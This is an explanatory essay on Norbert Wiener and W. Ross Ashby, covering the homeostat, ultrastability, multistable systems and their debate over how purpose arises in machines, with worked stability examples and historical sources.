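# Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby on the homeostat, ultrastability and purpose in machines

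## Who were Wiener and Ashby, and when did they exchange ideas?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who worked on many of the same problems in his spare time. In March 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine of four interacting units that searches for connections that make it stable. Both men wanted to know how something built from ordinary matter can behave as if it had a purpose. Wiener thought highly of the idea behind the homeostat, but his explanation of purpose began from a goal and the correction of errors, whereas Ashby's began from stability and selection. They reached the subject separately, and the record of their contact consists of a few letters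 and meetings between 1947 and 1953.

### Wiener, the anti-aircraft gun and the thermostat

A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so a gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to do this automatically. As Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, their predictor extrapolated an aircraft's path from its past positions, within the known limits on how aircraft can manoeuvre, and it never worked very well. Wiener took a general point about control from the project. To stay on target, a gun has to keep correcting itself as the aeroplane moves and the gun turns.

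The principle is negative feedback, which uses the difference between a system's present state and a reference state to reduce that difference. A room thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. The heating changes the temperature, and the temperature determines whether the heating stays on, so cause and effect run in a loop.

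An equilibrium is a state that a system does not leave unless disturbed, and it is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If someone opens a window in the heated room for a minute, the temperature drops and then climbs back to about 20 °C, so the room has a stable equilibrium there. An unheated room also has a stable equilibrium, at the outdoor temperature, although nobody set it. Feedback does not guarantee stability. If the thermostat responds too slowly, the heating stays on after the room is warm and comes back on too late, and the temperature can swing above and below 20 °C indefinitely. A system that repeatedly goes through the same series of states is in a cycle.

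The physiologist Walter Cannon used the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady, for instance by sweating when it is too hot and shivering when it is too cold. Ashby named his machine, the homeostat, after this word (British Library, 2016).

In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper that connected purpose with feedback. Wiener coined "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, in the summer of 1947. His book *Cybernetics* (1948), which he dedicated to Rosenblueth, made him and the word famous.

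### Ashby's theory before cybernetics had a name

Ashby had no wartime project to draw on. He studied zoology at Cambridge and medicine in London, and from 1930 he worked in mental hospitals, first as a psychiatrist and then, at Northampton, as pathologist, bacteriologist and biochemist. In 1947 he moved to Barnwood House, a private hospital near Gloucester, to study the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. He recorded his theory in a journal that he began in May 1928 and kept for the rest of his life. In ashby.info's *Biography*, his daughter Jill describes the journal as a retreat, unrelated to his daily work, where he could daydream about the brain.

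In 1940 Ashby published a short paper, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", in the *Journal of Mental Science*, on how a physical mechanism could show adaptive behaviour previously credited only to living things. In his view, an organism keeps a vital quantity such as its temperature in stable equilibrium. He called the mechanism a "functional circuit", because it responded to its own success or failure, and only later recognised it as feedback. Asaro calls the paper the first to bring together the central concepts of cybernetics, and lists Ashby among several people who found those concepts independently.

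A thermostat is a poor model of learning, though, because one wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room, will go on making the room hotter. An animal in that position tries something else. Ashby's account of how a machine might do the same dates from the winter of 1940–41, just after he had an illness that fitted no textbook diagnosis. According to the journal summary for 4 January 1941 on ashby.info, the website that reproduces his notebooks, he supposed that the cortex contains a representation of the environment that is more sensitive than the original. When events pushed some quantity outside the brain towards the edge of its stable range, its counterpart in the cortex would leave its stable range first. This "break" would switch the brain to a partly different organisation.

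Over the next two years Ashby made this more exact. He defined a step-function as a quantity that stays constant for a time and then jumps to a new value, and in October 1941 he concluded that any system able to alter its own organisation must contain step-functions. In June 1942 he saw that the jumps did not have to be well chosen. "Any change is as good as any other change", he wrote, since a system that lands in a bad arrangement breaks again. That November he wrote that the theory explained trial and error in terms of non-living matter, "but nothing more".

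Ashby's theory was slow to reach print. In February 1943 he noted that he had submitted it for publication for the third time, and ashby.info lists his paper "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error" under 1945. Asaro presents the random search for a workable arrangement as part of the 1940 paper, but from Ashby's notes it seems that the idea came to him the following winter. Either way, he had it at least six years before Wiener coined "cybernetics" and two years before the 1943 paper on purpose.

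In July 1949 the neurologist John Bates proposed a dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and Ashby was among the first names on his list, as Husbands and Holland report in *The Ratio Club*. The club also invited Wiener. He planned to attend at least once, but travel difficulties and poor health seem to have prevented him.

### Letters and meetings

By then the two men had been in touch for at least two years. In the winter of 1946–47 Ashby heard from two members of Wiener's circle, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. The earliest surviving letter from Wiener to Ashby is dated 5 May 1947, shortly before Wiener chose the word "cybernetics" and ten months before Ashby had a working homeostat. The British Library's catalogue of Ashby's correspondence, *W. Ross Ashby*, lists two more letters from Wiener, dated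 15 July 1952 and 8 April 1953, and none from Ashby to Wiener. It gives the letters' dates but not their contents, so they are evidence only that the two men knew each other.

Ashby gave his opinion of *Cybernetics* in a letter to the mathematician Alan Turing. In November 1946 Turing (1946) had advised Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE, the computer Turing was designing, "instead of building a special machine". Ashby built the machine anyway and later wrote to tell Turing so, adding that the ACE could probably imitate it. According to the summary on Archives Hub, he also approved in this letter of Wiener's attempt to show that the same principles apply to tracking devices, nervous systems and economies. Turing replied that he had not read Wiener yet. The catalogue entry gives no date for Ashby's letter, but he wrote it after the book came out and asked whether Turing would attend a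 meeting on 7 May, so it is probably from the spring of 1949.

Wiener and Ashby's first recorded meetings were in January 1951, at a Paris colloquium on calculating machines and human thought organised by the CNRS, the French national research centre. About 270 people attended, including most of Europe's leading computer builders and some neurologists. The printed programme, CNRS's *Les machines a calculer et la pensee humaine* (1951), lists Ashby first on the afternoon of Friday 12 January, presenting the homeostat. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter follows with his "artificial animals", small robots that moved about on their own, and Wiener is third, with a talk on the computing machine and form. A photograph shows Ashby, McCulloch, Walter and Wiener there together. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, is unimpressed by both presentations. He finds little substance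 in Wiener's paper, and in the homeostat "a nice illusion of directed behaviour".

A card from Ashby's index of personal notes, reproduced in ashby.info's *Other Index 13*, has the line "I meet Norbert Weiner" (misspelt) and refers to two pages of his journal. The first page gives no place name but lies between summaries for 29 December 1950 and 16 January 1951, so the meeting was probably in Paris. The second is for 20 January at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where Walter worked and Ashby regularly visited on Thursdays. According to a note on ashby.info, Ashby met both Wiener and Walter there.

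A summary dated eight days later reads, in full, "Wiener's opinion on the 'absolute' system". Ashby called a system absolute if its present state determines what it does next. The summary omits the opinion itself, and most of the others are equally bare. Their dates are also approximate, since a date often belongs to the next entry on the same page. The summaries are good evidence of when the two men talked, and sometimes of the topic, but seldom of what either argued.

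The index also lists a "Discussion with Wiener" for May 1951. Its page falls between summaries for 9 and 23 May, in a part of the journal where Ashby was working out how machines gain and lose information.

In March 1952 Ashby travelled to the United States for the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics, in New York, to which McCulloch had invited him. He also made other visits during what he called "a somewhat hectic twelve days". His itinerary lists Wiener at MIT, along with the logician Walter Pitts and the young Marvin Minsky. It lists Wiener again after the conference, under Cambridge, where MIT is, and before a visit to Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories. Both entries place Wiener in Cambridge, although the short account of Ashby's career in the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* could give the impression that the two met at the conference.

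Ashby also commented on Wiener's work in a volume of Wiener's collected papers. He wrote one page on "Time and Organization", a 1955 paper that the editor grouped with two others on brain rhythms. In the same volume, Ashby comments on the epilogue to a book about neurocybernetics and on four of Wiener's pieces about homeostasis, dating from 1951 to 1963, so the editor evidently wanted him to cover homeostasis.

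### The disagreement about cycles

Ashby did record both his own view and Wiener's on one technical question about DAMS, the Dispersive and Multistable System. DAMS was his next machine after the homeostat, and ashby.info's *Other Index 4* describes it as 100 randomly connected valves. A version of it first worked on Christmas Day 1950. In the summary for 16 January 1951, Ashby noted that Wiener expected cycles to be common in DAMS, but wrote, "I say they will be few."

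Ashby had done some work on the question. *Volume 13 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* contains a calculation on the tendency of a multistable system to develop cycles, on the same page as the first note of his meeting Wiener.

The question bears on whether such a machine can adapt at all. A machine with a finite number of states, each of which determines the next, must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat itself. If it repeats a single state, it has come to rest. If it repeats a longer sequence, it is in a cycle. In November 1942 Ashby had equated adapted behaviour with the behaviour of a system around a point of equilibrium, so he needed the machine to settle. If Wiener was right, a large network with random wiring would often cycle instead.

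Ashby's theory did leave room for cycles. In the spring of 1951 he worked out what happens to an observer's uncertainty about an absolute system. An observer who does not know the starting state has many possibilities to consider, but different histories merge over time, leaving fewer possibilities. Ashby found that the uncertainty always falls to log₂ η, where η is the number of stable states and cycles in the system. With eight such endings, three yes-or-no questions would be enough to find out which one the system had reached. He cautioned that the formula assumes the endings are equally probable, which they are not.

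Ashby continued to discount cycles in his design work. By mid-June 1951 he was leaving them out of his calculations, "as they will probably be rare", and was worried instead that DAMS was likely to have too few resting states. But he did not treat Wiener's prediction as settled. The January summary refers to three later pages of the journal, two of which he wrote in 1956 or early 1957.

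## How did the homeostat adapt, and what were its limits?

The homeostat was much simpler than DAMS, and Ashby could describe it completely. According to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), he built it in his spare time from war-surplus Royal Air Force switch gear, partly at home and partly in a storage area at his hospital. It had two feedback loops. The first kept the machine steady, much as a thermostat does, as long as its connections were right. The second changed the connections when they were wrong.

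### The first loop

Each of the four units has a pivoted magnet carrying a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough are at different voltages, so the voltage on the wire depends on which way the magnet points. A valve (vacuum tube) converts this voltage into an output current. Ashby explains in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that the current is roughly proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position. It is zero at the centre and flows in opposite directions on either side. A vane in the water slows the magnet's movement.

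Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself, so four currents pass through coils next to each magnet and together turn it. For each current, one control sets the direction and another sets what fraction gets through. When one magnet moves, its unit's current changes and moves the other magnets, and their units' currents then act on the first. Depending on the settings, the magnets either return to the centre after a push or move away from it faster and faster.

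Ashby's equation for unit i is:

d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j(dxᵢ/dt)

Here xᵢ is the angle of the unit's magnet, and the left-hand side is its acceleration. The number aᵢₖ is the strength and direction of unit k's effect on unit i. The constant h sets how strongly the currents turn the magnet, and j sets how strongly friction slows it, both relative to the magnet's inertia.

If friction is heavy, momentum hardly matters, and a magnet's speed is nearly proportional to the push from its coils. With a suitable unit of time, the equation then becomes x′ = Ax, where x is the list of angles, x′ is their rates of change and A is the table of connection strengths.

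Two units are enough to show how much a single connection matters. Suppose each magnet pulls itself back towards the centre with strength 1 and pushes the other in its own direction with strength 2:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 2x₂
x₂′ = 2x₁ − x₂

The table A is then [[−1, 2], [2, −1]]. Its eigenvalues, the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of motion, are 1 and −3, so the first pattern grows and the second dies away. If both magnets start 5° to the right, each pushes the other further, and they reach 45° after about 2.2 units of time.

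Reversing the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 gives x₂′ = −2x₁ − x₂, and the eigenvalues become −1 ± 2i. The imaginary part means that the magnets swing from side to side, and the −1 means that the swings shrink to about 4% of their size with each full swing. The system that ran away before is now stable, but this depends on friction. In the full equation, with h equal to 1, the swings grow if j is less than 2.

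### The second loop

In this example somebody had to reverse the connection, but the homeostat can do it without an operator. Each unit can receive its inputs through a uniselector, a rotary telephone switch whose 25 positions each give different connections. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, its output current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the uniselector moves to its next position. It moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. The relay then opens, and the switch stays where it is.

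Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches step through their positions in a fixed order, but Ashby took the values at those positions from a published table of random numbers, so the next setting is no more likely to work than the last. At one step every two or three seconds, going through all the combinations would take between nine and fourteen days.

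The length of the pause between steps matters. Suppose the two magnets in the example have both moved out to 45° when the switch reverses the connection. The new setting is good, but it carries magnet 1 out to about 48° before bringing it back. A machine that switched again immediately would discard it. But waiting too long on a bad setting could seriously damage the machine.

The positions of the uniselectors are the machine's step-functions. The magnets' angles represent what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. In a talk at the March 1952 Macy conference, quoted by Malapi-Nelson, Ashby compared an organism to a ship's engineer who must keep the needles on a row of dials within their proper limits.

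Ultrastability, the idea Wiener admired, is a system's capacity to change its own parameters whenever a variable leaves its limits, until it reaches a stable arrangement. Ashby's example is an automatic pilot connected in reverse to the ailerons, which control an aeroplane's roll. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep making every roll worse, like the thermostat wired backwards. An ultrastable one would start changing its connections as the roll increased, and would level the plane once it reached a suitable setting. It doesn't need a part to detect good settings, because only a bad setting triggers another change.

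Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how a variable that is essential to life can go out of bounds without killing the organism. Ashby's partial answer is that the changes must begin before the variable reaches the lethal level. (In the Macy talk he was less careful and called the 45° position itself "lethal".) But then the limit that starts the search is only a warning level, and something must have set it correctly beforehand. For animals, Ashby attributed this to natural selection. He also described a seven-year-old girl who lacked such a warning because she could not feel pain. She had broken her arm without complaint when she was one, and her mother had found her leaning unconcernedly against a hot stove.

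### What Ashby's recordings showed

Ashby recorded the magnets' movements as lines on a chart, with a mark wherever a uniselector moved. In the simplest experiment, one unit acted only on itself. When he reversed the connection between its output and its input, the magnet ran to its limit, and the uniselector's first new position brought it back. After he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He pushed the magnet aside after each recovery to check that it returned.

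A second experiment used two units. Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first the pair was stable, and when unit 2 moved up on the chart, unit 1 moved up too. Ashby then reversed his connection, and the pair became unstable. The uniselector moved once, which reversed the other connection and made the pair stable again. Now, when unit 2 moved up, unit 1 moved down.

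In the third experiment, Ashby tested the machine on a change he had not thought of until after he had built it. With three units connected and stable, he joined the front two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors moved until they reached a setting that made it stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting suited the machine only with the fibre in place.

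This is good evidence that the search did not depend on a list of faults the designer had foreseen. The test was not especially hard, though, because two magnets that have to move together count as one variable in Ashby's equations, so the machine had fewer variables to stabilise. The charts are also single recordings, so they show that the search can succeed but not how often it does.

### Was this learning?

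At the Macy conference several people, notably Wiener's wartime collaborator Julian Bigelow, objected that random resetting is not learning. The homeostat stops when it happens to reach a setting that works, and a failed setting has no effect on which one it tries next.

Ashby credited the homeostat with "rudimentary" learning and memory, based on a modest definition of learning. In *Design for a Brain*, he says the common theme in definitions of learning is that a past experience changes an organism's behaviour, and notes that most psychologists also require the new behaviour to be better adapted than the old. The homeostat meets this standard because it behaves differently after a reversal, and the new behaviour lasts and is stable where the old was not.

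Ashby also trained the machine. He moved the magnet of unit 1 and watched unit 2. If unit 2 moved in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing the magnet of unit 3 past its limit, which set off the uniselectors. After two punishments, unit 2 moved in the opposite direction, and it did so again in the next two tests. The trainer is part of the feedback loop. His rule makes the forbidden response unstable, so the machine gets rid of it just as it does any other unstable arrangement.

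But Ashby conceded most of the objection's important points. The homeostat's adaptation can be called learning, but the learning doesn't accumulate. If the homeostat adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to start again and is no faster the second time. A child, he noted, does not forget two times two by learning two times three. The homeostat also shows no gradual improvement, because a setting either works or fails.

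Ashby got partly round this by repeatedly switching one of the homeostat's connections back and forth, so that two environments alternated. The uniselectors kept moving until they reached a setting that was stable in both, as he had predicted in his journal in July 1942. But such settings quickly become rare as environments are added. If a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, it has a one in a hundred chance of suiting two. Ashby worked out that if the machine takes a second on average to adapt to one environment, it takes about a minute and a half to adapt to three, and 3.2 billion centuries to adapt to twenty.

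### The cost of blind search

Ashby had long been aware of the problem. In May 1942, according to ashby.info, he considered the objection that a million neurons have a negligible chance of all being properly adjusted. He replied that there is usually no single right solution, since any arrangement that puts the equilibrium in the right place will do. This is true, and it helps a machine with four units, but by the time he wrote *Design for a Brain* he no longer thought it was enough.

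Ashby calculated how long a system of 1,000 parts would take to become stable if each part had an even chance of doing so in any given second. The answer depends on whether the parts that become stable stay that way.

| How the parts become stable | Average time | Time that Ashby printed |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
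| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| All at once, each keeping its own success | about 11 seconds | about half a second |

The first row is like flipping 1,000 coins together, over and over, until all of them come up heads at once. In the second row, each part takes two seconds on average and has to wait for the one before it. In the third row, about half of the remaining parts succeed every second, so about 500 are left after one second, 250 after two and one after ten.

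Ashby's figures for the second and third rows are wrong. His formula for the second row divides the number of parts by the chance of success, which gives 2,000 seconds. It seems that he multiplied by a half instead of dividing by it, since that gives 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes. The same mistake would explain the half-second in the third row, where his formula gives two seconds. But two seconds is the average for a single part, and the system has to wait for the slowest of the thousand. His conclusion still holds, because the gap between the first row and the other two is so vast.

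A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats the parts' chances as independent, when in a fully connected machine each unit's stability depends on all the others. Ashby therefore also tested tables of connections filled with random numbers. For two variables, the chance of stability is one in four, or three in four if each variable on its own returns to its resting point, as both do in the example above. The chance appeared to become small as the tables grew. Ashby admitted that his results "prove little", but he suggested assuming that large systems are unstable unless there is evidence otherwise. A homeostat with as many units as the brain has nerve cells would, in practice, never settle.

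The homeostat could not avoid a danger in advance, however quickly it adapted, because it changed its behaviour only after a variable had started to go wrong. If one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre for good, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. Ashby pointed out that animals have the same weakness, and that traps and poisons exploit it.

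### Multistable systems and DAMS

The table suggests dividing the machine into parts that can succeed separately. In April 1943, well before he built the homeostat, Ashby described in his journal how a machine could become better adapted as one part after another reached equilibrium. But the parts can't stay separate permanently, because a brain has to coordinate what it does. In Ashby's example, a beginner learning to drive may steer towards the pavement when changing gear. A skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering, yet can still combine the two at a corner.

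Ashby therefore wanted parts that affect each other only some of the time. He got this from variables that stay constant for a while and then become active, as a nerve cell does if it responds only above a threshold. While a variable is constant, it passes on no changes, so it temporarily separates the parts on either side of it. A multistable system consists of many ultrastable parts loosely joined in this way, so that each can adapt without upsetting all the others.

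Ashby showed the principle on the homeostat by putting bars across the troughs of two units, so that their magnets could move to only one side. Unit 1 then interacted with unit 2 when unit 1's magnet was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first setting made units 1 and 2 unstable. The second stabilised that pair but not units 1 and 3, and the third stabilised units 1 and 3 but not units 1 and 2. The fourth also failed, and the fifth stabilised both pairs.

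A system could also learn a second behaviour without losing the first if walls of constant variables separated the parts active in the first from the step-functions changed by the new learning. Ashby argued that a multistable system would tend to adapt piece by piece because that is faster, and a fast process uses up the opportunities before a slow one can. He compared this to a chemical reaction that on paper requires thirteen molecules to collide at once but in fact happens in a series of simpler steps.

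The argument shows that this kind of learning is possible but doesn't guarantee it. Nothing ensures that the walls will be in the right places, and Ashby claimed only that multistable systems are "at least partly free" from excessive slowness. He kept working on the theory after the book came out, and in an entry in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1956) he noted that he had a better proof than the book's that the learning parts must be separated.

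DAMS was Ashby's attempt to build such a system, but it does not seem to have given him a demonstration as clear as the glass fibre. The *Personal Notes* on ashby.info list a decision to make a second version, and the page number indicates that he made it after February 1957. The site's index entries for that version include a plan to invent a game for it and "let it show what it is good at".

### Later robots

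Later researchers built ultrastable robots, though Di Paolo remarked in 2006 that there were few of them. In his own experiment, from 2000, Di Paolo used robots that artificial evolution had selected for moving towards light and for keeping the activity of their artificial neurons steady. When a neuron's activity became too high or too low, its connections could change. After Di Paolo swapped a robot's left and right sensors, it became unstable, its connections started to change, and eventually it moved towards light again. The robot's essential variables were the activity levels of its neurons, so it had no direct measure of whether it was approaching the light. Presumably it recovered because evolution had already tied steady activity to approaching light, an advantage the homeostat did not have.

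Battle stayed closer to Ashby's design in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Ashby had suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek out bright places, and Battle built a small wheeled robot in which two simulated homeostat units drove the motors. If the light became too dim or a motor's output reached its limit, the program chose new connection strengths at random. The program checked every three seconds and counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. The robot also had some help from outside the homeostat, including a routine that brought it back if it strayed too far from the lamp.

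Battle's robot found many stable settings. In one, it circled the lamp in reverse, once every 6.7 seconds. In many of the others, it just spun on the spot, which met the search's only requirement by keeping the level of light constant.

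## Where does a machine's purpose come from?

Battle's spinning robot was well adapted by Ashby's standard, because it kept the light constant. It probably had no purpose by the standard that Wiener and two colleagues published in 1943, because it was not heading for anything. Wiener and his colleagues started with a goal and asked whether the machine was moving towards it, whereas Ashby tried to describe a machine without mentioning goals and then explain why it seems to have one.

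### The 1943 definition

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). In 1943 scientists generally distrusted teleology because it seemed to put a cause after its effect. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep the idea of purpose and drop the backward cause. They looked at objects only from the outside and defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They then divided behaviour into two classes and kept dividing one of the resulting classes, making four divisions in all.

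| What they asked | The half they went on with | The half they left |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown object |
| Is the behaviour directed to a goal? | Purposeful, such as a homing torpedo | Purposeless, such as a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide it on the way? | Feedback, such as a homing torpedo | No feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog |
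| Does it allow for where the goal will be? | Predictive, such as a cat running to head off a mouse | Not predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

They also ranked predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, because the clock is not moving towards any final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. They admitted that the definition was vague, but thought the concept too useful to give up.

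They also wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", which seems to contradict their own example of a snake whose strike at a frog is too fast for its eyes to correct. They avoided the contradiction by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. This makes the requirement much weaker, because aiming once doesn't involve correcting an error. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the remaining error.

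In these cases, no later event has to cause an earlier one. A torpedo turns because its present course is wrong, and the later explosion plays no part in the explanation. A teleological machine can therefore be completely deterministic.

Their medical evidence came from patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light and overcorrects each time it overshoots will miss in the same way. Because of this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

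In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering sees this extension of one engineering principle to machines, animals and people as the founding step of the field. But the 1943 paper explains only what it is for a machine to have a goal, not how a machine comes to have one. The torpedo got its goal from the people who built it.

### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions covered far too much. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, he pointed out, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper he was criticising never defined "correlation", so he took it to mean any mutual relationship, which almost any two objects have. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without quietly bringing in human purposes.

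In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that there was "little, if anything" in their earlier paper that Taylor did not object to. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car pursuing a man. If the car behaves the same way whether a person or a mechanism steers it, an observer has the same reason to call its behaviour purposeful.

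They also complained that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was. He accepted this in a rejoinder in the same October issue of Philosophy of Science (1950) and gave an account of purpose based on desire and belief. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

The motionless object is a weak objection to the 1943 account, whose first division excludes it because it supplies no energy. It is harder to identify a machine's goal, since a torpedo that sinks a ship also uses up its fuel and ends in pieces on the seabed, and any of these could be its "final condition". The best answer is to vary the conditions and see whether the torpedo changes course. It turns if the ship moves, but not if the sea is deeper. This test identifies the goal without referring to anyone's desires, but it works only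 where there is feedback, and Taylor could still object that it shows steering and not desire. If purpose requires desire, neither Wiener nor Ashby explained purpose.

### Ashby's alternative

Ashby ruled out purpose as an explanation from the start. In *Design for a Brain* he never explains an action by the advantage it will bring later. He thought this would be circular, because behaviour that seems directed to an end was what he had to explain. He assumed instead that an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical state at that moment allows nothing else.

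Ashby's method describes a system without referring to a goal. An observer chooses some quantities that a pointer on a dial could show, and their values at one moment are the system's state. The observer starts the system from many different states and records what happens each time. He is looking for an absolute system, which the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain* calls "state-determined".

Ashby's main example is a kitten and a fire. A kitten that first meets a fire may walk almost into it, spit at it or try to sniff it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Most people would say the cat wants to be warm. Ashby treats the cat and the fire as one system, because the fire affects the cat and the cat's movements change how much heat it receives. The cat's temperature, an essential variable, stays within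 limits. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and a "goal" is the state in which such a system settles.

An observer still has to judge which variables are essential, as Ashby knew. In October 1943 he wrote in his journal that adaptation is an idea "which we bring to the data" and does not exist in the facts themselves. Wiener and his colleagues took a similar view when they wrote that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

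### Does goal-seeking need feedback?

The homeostat depended on feedback, but in the late spring of 1948, within a few months of finishing it, Ashby wrote that the concept of negative feedback was "just too simple to be worth anything". A few pages later he called it "most unsuitable as a fundamental concept".

His earlier work suggests a reason. In August 1943 he had looked at chains of variables that affect each other in a circle, and found that the system may be stable even if an increase leads back to a further increase. The two magnets in the earlier example, which ran away when each pushed the other with strength 2, show how. If the push is only 0.5, the equations are:

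x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂
x₂′ = 0.5x₁ − x₂

The feedback between the magnets is still positive, but the growth rates are now −0.5 and −1.5, so every disturbance dies away. Negative feedback can also produce growing swings, as it does in the cerebellar patients. We therefore can't tell whether a machine is stable from the sign of a loop alone. The number of loops also rises quickly as units are added. Four units that each act on the other three form 20 loops, not counting each unit's effect on itself.

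On 3 October 1949 Ashby went further and wrote that goal-seeking behaviour "does not necessarily imply feedback". A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom although no part of it measures how far it has to go. Ashby soon qualified this, writing that "strong goal-seeking usually needs a servo-mechanism", a device that corrects its own errors. He added that a part needs feedback to be more stable than it would be by itself.

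Stability remained Ashby's basic idea, but he had come to treat feedback as a powerful way of getting it. For example, suppose a steady disturbance would shift a quantity 10 units from its resting place before the quantity's natural tendency to return balanced the push. If feedback adds a correction nine times as strong as that tendency, the quantity shifts only 10/(1 + 9) = 1 unit.

### Wiener's praise

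Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book on cybernetics for general readers, in 1950 and revised it in 1954. His praise of Ashby is in the second chapter of the revised edition, *Progress and Entropy*, and is probably not in the original. The historian Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, lists comment on Ashby's work among the additions, and the chapter cites books by Ashby and Walter from 1952 and 1953. Heims also says that Wiener learned of this work only in the early 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with Wiener's letter to Ashby of May 1947.

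The chapter is about how order can increase in one place while disorder, or entropy, increases overall. Wiener is warier of the word "purpose" here than he was in 1943, and groups it with "life" and "soul" as "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking". He then turns to Darwin's account of evolution, in which living things vary in many directions and also tend to resemble their ancestors, and natural selection removes the badly adapted ones. The forms that remain look as if somebody had designed them for a purpose.

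Wiener saw the same reasoning in Ashby's work. A machine with a fairly random structure has some patterns of activity near equilibrium and others far from it. Those near equilibrium last, and the others soon give way. Anyone who looks at the machine later will therefore probably find it in a lasting pattern, with its parts working together. The machine appears purposeful, although nobody built it that way, because "purposelessness is in its very nature transitory".

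The effect can be large. Suppose a machine picks patterns at random, and one in a hundred lasts 1,000 seconds while the rest last one second each. The machine will spend about 91% of its time in the long-lasting patterns.

Wiener called the idea of a random mechanism that finds its own purpose through learning "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day" and expected it to be useful in automation. He referred to "Ashby's machine" but did not name the homeostat.

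Wiener then goes beyond the appearance of purpose. He claims that in the overwhelming majority of cases, a machine designed to avoid certain kinds of breakdown "will look for purposes which it can fulfill". He gives no calculation or experiment to support this.

The comparison with Darwin is also only partly right. Darwin's process needs inheritance as well as selection, so that each generation can build on the successes of the last, but the homeostat keeps nothing from a failed setting when it tries another. A multistable system comes closer, because parts that have already adapted can stay as they are while others change.

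Ashby himself had described his theory as a kind of natural selection of behaviour, in which whatever is unstable destroys itself just as the dead fail to breed. In September 1952 he noted that he aimed to show that the two kinds of adaptation were identical, but in August 1953 he wrote that he was "still totally unable to write Darwinian ideas in any rigorous way".

### Can stability explain purpose?

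Lasting is not enough for purpose, since a stone lasts longer than any animal and nobody thinks it has one. Wiener comes close to making this point when he says that in the long run "the great trivial purpose of maximum entropy" will outlast all others. At maximum entropy everything is at the same temperature and nothing new happens, yet this would be the most purposeful state of all if lasting were enough.

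Ashby replies that stability would "mean little" if the system were inert, but the brain is active and complex. A car with a full tank and no driver will soon wreck itself if it starts moving. An active system that stays within its limits must be coordinating what it does. This is not enough to show purpose, since a candle flame is also active and keeps its shape. But when one arrangement fails, the homeostat searches until it finds another that gives the same result, and reaching the same end by different means is much closer to what people ordinarily call purpose.

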